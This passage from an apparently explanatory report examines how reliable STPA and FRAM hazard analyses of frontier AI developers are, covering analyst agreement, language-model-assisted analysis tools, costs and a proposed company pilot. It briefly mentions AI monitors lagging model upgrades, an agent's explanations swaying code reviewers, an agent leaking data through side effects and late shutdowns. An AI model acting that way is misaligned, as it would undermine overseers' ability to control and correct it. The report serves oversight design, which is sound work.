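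Li and colleagues warn that their data miss harms that build up slowly, because the incident databases record single events. The data therefore cannot show whether the diffuse harms in registers are common. The researchers also warn that the data probably under-represent failures in design and development, partly because companies have little reason to publish what they find during testing. This warning applies directly to late halts and outdated safeguards. The breach of Hugging Face and the UK institute's runaway tests took place in 2026, after the study, and outsiders learned about the decisions behind them largely because OpenAI and the institute chose to publish accounts. Without those accounts, a database would have recorded an intrusion at one company and some malicious code sent to a software project, and both would have looked like ordinary cybercrime.

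## Judging whether an exercise can be relied on

Readers of an STPA report can rarely repeat the analysis, but they can check what went into it. The table of unsafe control actions is a good place to start because anyone can count its entries and gaps.

### What a full table can still omit

Analysts consider all four types of unsafe control action for each control action in their diagram. The coding-agent study by Carlucci and colleagues has seven control actions, so its table has 28 cells. Suppose the diagram also included a regulator that could demand documents from the company and order it to suspend the agent. These two control actions would add eight cells, and nothing in the original table would show that they were missing. The analysts could complete all 28 cells perfectly and never consider a suspension order that comes too late.

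A search for unsafe control actions can be complete only for the analysts' diagram of the system. A reader can test the diagram by listing everybody who can start, change, restrict or stop the system. If anybody on the list is missing from the diagram, the analysts should be able to explain why.

Blank cells also need an explanation. The 22 entries in the coding-agent study occupy 19 of the 28 cells, and the other nine contain only a dash. A dash may mean that the analysts found nothing or that they never considered the cell. The tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, which uses a language model to draft STPA tables, requires either an unsafe control action or a written reason why none applies. The reasons are still worth reading, because in one test a model's answers broke off in eight cells and the tool recorded those cells as not applicable. The tool's log records this, but a reader who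 saw only the table might have thought the cells were harmless.

A standard diagram would make missing controllers easier to spot. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) provides one for software that monitors and adjusts itself, with a minimum set of unsafe control actions and causes to consider. The team found that its modelling steps often made it return to the source material to confirm details. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent, but Mylius suggests that developers could work out common boundaries and control actions through an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum.

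### Whether other analysts would agree

Carlucci and colleagues expect other analysts to reach different results. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which they say should make analysts' judgements open to audit rather than eliminate them. This defence is reasonable, since a reader can see that their STPA diagram has only three controllers and can object. But it does not show how much analysts would disagree. A company could act on one report if two teams usually shared nine findings in ten, but it would need several if they shared three in ten.

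Studies from outside AI give some reason for caution. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) examined STPA and two related methods, measuring how consistent each analyst's results were over time and how well they matched a reference analysis. STPA identified the most risks, but all three methods were only weakly to moderately reliable and valid, with no statistically significant differences between them. The study did not measure agreement between analysts, but analysts who cannot closely reproduce their own results are unlikely to agree closely with each other.

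*Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks*, by McCormack, Read and Hulme, compares four methods on a hypothetical manual-handling job. STPA found the largest share of the risks in a benchmark analysis, had the second-lowest rate of false alarms and matched the benchmark best overall. However, a different analyst applied each method, so STPA's result may reflect the analyst as much as the method.

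Combining several people's analyses may help. Dallat, Salmon and Goode found in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* that a related method was highly valid when they pooled the participants' analyses. If the same is true of STPA, a company would do better to have three people work separately and merge their lists than to have them produce one list together. The merged list would also include everyone's false alarms, so someone would have to review it.

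No published study appears to have measured how closely separate analysts agree when they apply STPA to the same AI system. Any such study will have to define what counts as the same finding. One analyst may write that an engineer stops the agent too late, and another that an operator delays the shutdown. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* describes this problem in a comparison of the output of different language models. Comparing identifiers showed total disagreement, because the models had given the same controllers different names. Comparing the words in each entry produced some matches, and comparing meanings raised the match rate by a further 43 to 61 percentage points.

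The agreement rate also depends on the formula used to calculate it. Suppose two analysts each list 20 unsafe control actions and have 12 in common. Each has found 60% of what the other found, but the shared entries make up only 43% of the 28 different entries across both lists. A reader needs to know both the matching rule and the formula to interpret an agreement rate.

### Public documents and daily work

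FRAM specialists distinguish work as imagined, which procedures describe, from work as done. Carlucci and colleagues had information only about the first. They had feared that public documents would contain too little detail, but found enough to build a plausible model of a developer. Where the documents did not mention a practice common across the industry, they assumed the developer followed it. Readers should ask for a list of these assumptions, since each could be wrong for a particular company.

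*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes an incident in which a safeguard existed in the design but did nothing in practice. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running.) A Google program reduces the computing quota of any internal service that consistently uses less than its share. In 2021 the program received a figure for one critical service that was far too low, and it calculated a new quota well below what the service needed. Google had built in a delay of several weeks so that somebody could catch such a mistake, but the system never notified anyone of the pending cut. The cut took effect and caused a significant outage.

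An analyst who read only the design documents could easily have counted the delay as a safeguard. The useful question was who would receive the warning. Google's engineers say they often understand a system's feedback less well than its commands, so a reader should check that the analysts examined both.

Carlucci and colleagues planned a way to test their STECA findings against outside evidence. They worked out what a coherent description of a developer would need to contain, then checked each requirement against operational research, investigative reporting and whistleblower accounts. They marked each one as evidenced, violated or unknown, and treated every unknown as something a developer should disclose. The main patterns they report, such as the power to pause a model having no owner, come from the stage before this check.

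A developer could settle many of these questions with records it already has or with a short trial. The table lists five of the team's findings, each with evidence that would help settle it. Carlucci and colleagues suggest some of the measurements, and the trials are original to this report.

| Finding from public documents | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|
| Nobody is named to pause a model | The written authority of the person on duty, and a timed drill at a weekend |
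| Safeguards loosen together over time | Monthly counts of permission exceptions, deleted alert rules and agent-written code per reviewer |
| Monitors lag behind a model upgrade | The share of planted attacks that the monitors catch in the weeks before and after an upgrade |
| An agent's explanation sways code reviewers | The share of planted faults that reviewers catch with and without the explanation |
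| Oversight staff stop an agent too late | Times of the first alert, the decision and the halt in past incidents |

The team also reports two ideas that it dropped from the FRAM analysis. One was that the agent might leak data through the side effects of its work, which the team judged unrealistic given the controls it had assumed. The other turned out to be ordinary software maintenance. Reporting rejected ideas is a good sign because it shows that the analysts did not keep everything they thought of. It also lets a developer that lacks one of the assumed controls put the first idea back on its list.

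### When a language model helps with the analysis

Carlucci and colleagues used language models in all three parts of their study. The models drafted and grouped the loss scenarios, and helped read the description of the company, check findings against sources and suggest links between activities. The team reviewed the output, but its statement on using language models does not name them. A reader would want to know which models and versions the team used and how many of their suggestions people rejected, though a low rejection rate could mean either that the models did well or that the reviewers were not strict.

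ChatGPT and Gemini did poorly when Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, had each carry out STPA and FRAM alone. ChatGPT was generally more thorough and kept more closely to the requested format, but neither model reasoned about the system as a whole or built on its own earlier answers. The second fault is serious in STPA because every step depends on the one before. A model can list a hazard in the first step and then, in the third, produce a tidy table of unsafe control actions that omits it.

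Both products have since moved to newer models, so the result is a poor guide to what they can do now. How people use a model also matters. In *How can large language models assist with a FRAM analysis?*, Sujan, Slater and Crumpton worked through healthcare and aviation examples in conversation with ChatGPT and Google's Bard, later renamed Gemini. They came away more optimistic about models as an aid to safety analysts.

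A model can also produce more than people have time to check. Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. It helped them list 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Analysing the losses took a few minutes and cost less than $2, but a person would need almost 39 hours to read all the hazards at two minutes each. The team merged the hazards into 50 with the model's help and some human supervision, then explored controls for three. One of the three was the lack of a central monitoring dashboard, which is a missing control rather than a hazard under the *STPA Handbook*'s definition.

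*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, from July 2026, has the most detailed figures on how much the choice of model affects the results. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues at Iowa State University built a tool in which ordinary software lays out the table and a language model fills in the cells. They first had five models analyse an emergency braking system, a medical infusion pump and a drone's landing controller, with the same instructions and settings. GPT-4o averaged 45 unsafe control actions per system and Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 183, with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 in between.

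They then applied STPA to the tool itself and derived 29 rules for tools of this kind. Twenty-one concern the content of an analysis, such as not inventing safety standards, and eight concern records and checks, such as logging every call to the model. The team gave four models a description of the tool and used a keyword search to count how many of the rules appeared in the models' analyses.

| Model | Unsafe control actions | Content rules found (of 21) | Record and checking rules found (of 8) |
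|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48 | 9 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 48 | 12 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 128 | 15 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 248 | 17 | 8 |

In a separate test with pairs of models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together found 18 of the 21 content rules and all eight of the other rules. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini together found 12 of the content rules and three of the others. The team concludes that the models' ability, not the wording of the rules, limited the results.

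The scores are a rough measure. The GPT pair found only three of the eight record and checking rules when its instructions included the rules, but six when the team removed them all. The paper reports that fuller rules seemed to improve coverage in an earlier run, but that the effect disappeared when the team repeated the test under fixed settings. A longer description of the same tool also raised the GPT pair's score from three to eight, partly because the models wrote more. No safety engineers have scored the analyses, so nobody knows how many of Claude Sonnet 4's 248 entries were correct or useful.

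The spread from 48 to 248 unsafe control actions is the most useful result for a reader. The system and instructions were identical, so the number in a report depends heavily on who or what wrote it. Repeating a run does not replace a second analyst. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave exactly 128 entries in each of three runs, but it could have missed the same hazard every time.

Specific content rules improved the tool's behaviour. On 20 requests designed to provoke mistakes such as false citations, they raised the average score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest raised it only to 1.05. The team wrote both the requests and the scoring guide, so outsiders still need to confirm the size of the improvement.

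### Deciding what to fix first

STPA assigns no probabilities, so a company with 22 unsafe control actions and 250 loss scenarios has no obvious way to decide which to address first. Carlucci and colleagues deliberately leave their findings unranked. They argue that estimates of likelihood and severity need incident histories and other internal data, and that numbers based on public documents would suggest false precision. They had considered a fully quantitative method but rejected it for loss of control because there is no agreed way to break such an event into steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of how readily a model misbehaves are still immature.

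According to Kroll and colleagues, organisations that produce the numbers anyway often simply assert that each part has a low probability of failure, multiply these probabilities together, and then ignore the tiny result. The calculation gives them a false sense of control.

Counting the hazards linked to each unsafe control action does little to show which actions are most urgent. Mylius records these links partly to help set priorities, and prints them for four unsafe control actions. Three lead to the same 12 hazards and the fourth leads to 10, so by that count a failed memory wipe is as urgent as a delayed shutdown. Counting also treats all hazards as equally bad.

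Mylius's more practical suggestion is to choose the most important loss before looking for unsafe control actions, and to follow up only the actions that could lead to it. Analysts still have to draw the whole control structure diagram, but they save much of the later work. However, the choice of loss comes from outside STPA, usually from the company's existing ideas about threats, so the analysis leaves out threats nobody has thought of.

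A company can also order an unranked list by how bad and how permanent each loss would be, and by how quickly it can find out whether each problem exists. A phone call at night will show whether the person on duty knows how to stop an agent and has permission to do so. Finding out whether reviewers trust an agent too much takes a trial, so it makes sense to start with the call, even if nobody can say which problem is more likely.

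### What an analysis costs

Mylius answers five objections an AI company might raise: that STPA involves too much process, takes too many resources, needs expertise the company lacks, depends on subjective judgement, and duplicates what the company already does.

The main evidence on how much work an exercise takes is a pilot at Google, which Mylius cites from a 2021 account by Falzone and John Thomas, co-author of the *STPA Handbook*. Two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of a service. They found defects, and finding these at the design stage "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The pilot took five months of one person's work if part-time meant half of each week, or two months if it meant one day a week.

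Five months from two engineers is a small amount of work if the claim is right. But the claim is a judgement about what would have happened, made by people with an interest in the method, and no other pair of engineers spent the same five months using a different method. It also concerns outages, which Google has long experience of recognising, rather than the release of an AI model.

Google's later use of STPA is further evidence that the effort is manageable. In 2024 the company said that it had analysed some of its most complex systems in "engineer-weeks" each and had found hundreds of scenarios before they caused an outage. Google's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* describes adapting "pure" STPA to make it more practical and efficient for commercial software. By adapting the method, Google partly concedes the objection about process, and a reader of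 a shortened analysis should ask which steps the analysts left out.

Small analyses can take much less work. *STPA for program management* (2025) applied STPA to a programme that selects training materials on generative AI. Two facilitators and the programme's owner met for about an hour a week over four months, spending about 50 hours between them. However, the control diagram was simple, and a frontier developer has many more controllers.

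Mylius also argues that effort should be proportional to the harm, and that mistakes cost far more to fix later in development. Slides from SREcon (2025), a conference for reliability engineers, make the same case for Google's software, but label their comparison a "coarse characterization". For an AI developer, the cost of updating an analysis may matter more than the initial cost, because models and safeguards change every few months. Mylius expects much of the work to be reusable, since the diagram shows which control actions a change affects. No AI company has published figures that would test this.

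On expertise, Mylius replies that people can learn the method, and that someone who already works in system safety could do so within a few weeks. Many AI companies have few people with that background. Google developed its own course, which it describes in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*. Two of its employees also helped to teach a workshop in March 2026 that used *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice* (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus, 2026) as its material. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques*, 21 students analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The results suggest that beginners can produce useful results with STPA but need more time than with older methods. Hong and colleagues would give beginners a language model to help, which saves time, but beginners are also the least likely to notice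 what the model has missed.

Mylius responds to the charge of subjectivity by arguing that expert judgement may be the best method available when data are scarce and the possible harm is severe, because statistics cannot describe an event that has never happened. This is a good answer to critics who want probabilities, but it does not address the concern that two experts would reach different conclusions, which is reasonable given the results of Hulme and colleagues. A better response would be to have analysts work separately and publish where they differed.

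The last objection is that companies already have adequate ways of finding hazards. Mylius responds that nobody can verify the coverage of an unsystematic process. That is true of a workshop where experts suggest ideas, but STPA lets analysts check coverage only for what its diagram includes, as the example of the missing regulator shows.

### A trial inside an AI company

Mylius recommends that AI companies without a structured method settle the question of value with a small pilot, in seven steps:

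1. Choose one threat, and assign one or two people to analyse it.
2. Train them in STPA if necessary.
3. Have them interview people who know the system well, and draw the control structure.
4. Have them list the unsafe control actions and loss scenarios.
5. Review and prioritise the results, and compare them with the hazards the company already knew about.
6. Assess any new hazards, develop remedies, and repeat the analysis to see whether the remedies work.
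7. Track the cost, and weigh it against the number of new loss scenarios and the severity of the losses.

The interviews would supply much of what the published studies lack, because staff can explain how they work as well as what the procedure says. The comparison in the fifth step would show whether STPA found anything new to the company. But a new scenario may not be a real one, and people who have spent months on an analysis may judge its results generously. A company could reduce this problem by asking staff outside the pilot to judge the scenarios without knowing which method produced them. It could also have two analysts work separately at first, which would provide the missing figure on agreement between analysts for little extra money.

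No frontier AI developer appears to have reported running such a pilot on the release or internal use of a model. In June 2026 Carlucci and colleagues still described analysis with a developer's own data as future work. Google comes closest, since it builds frontier models and uses STPA, but its public collection of material on the method covers software reliability and Google Maps and lists no analysis of a decision to release a model. Companies may have run pilots privately. If so, outsiders could learn a good deal from only the hours spent and the number of new hazards confirmed, and publishing those figures would not expose any weakness.
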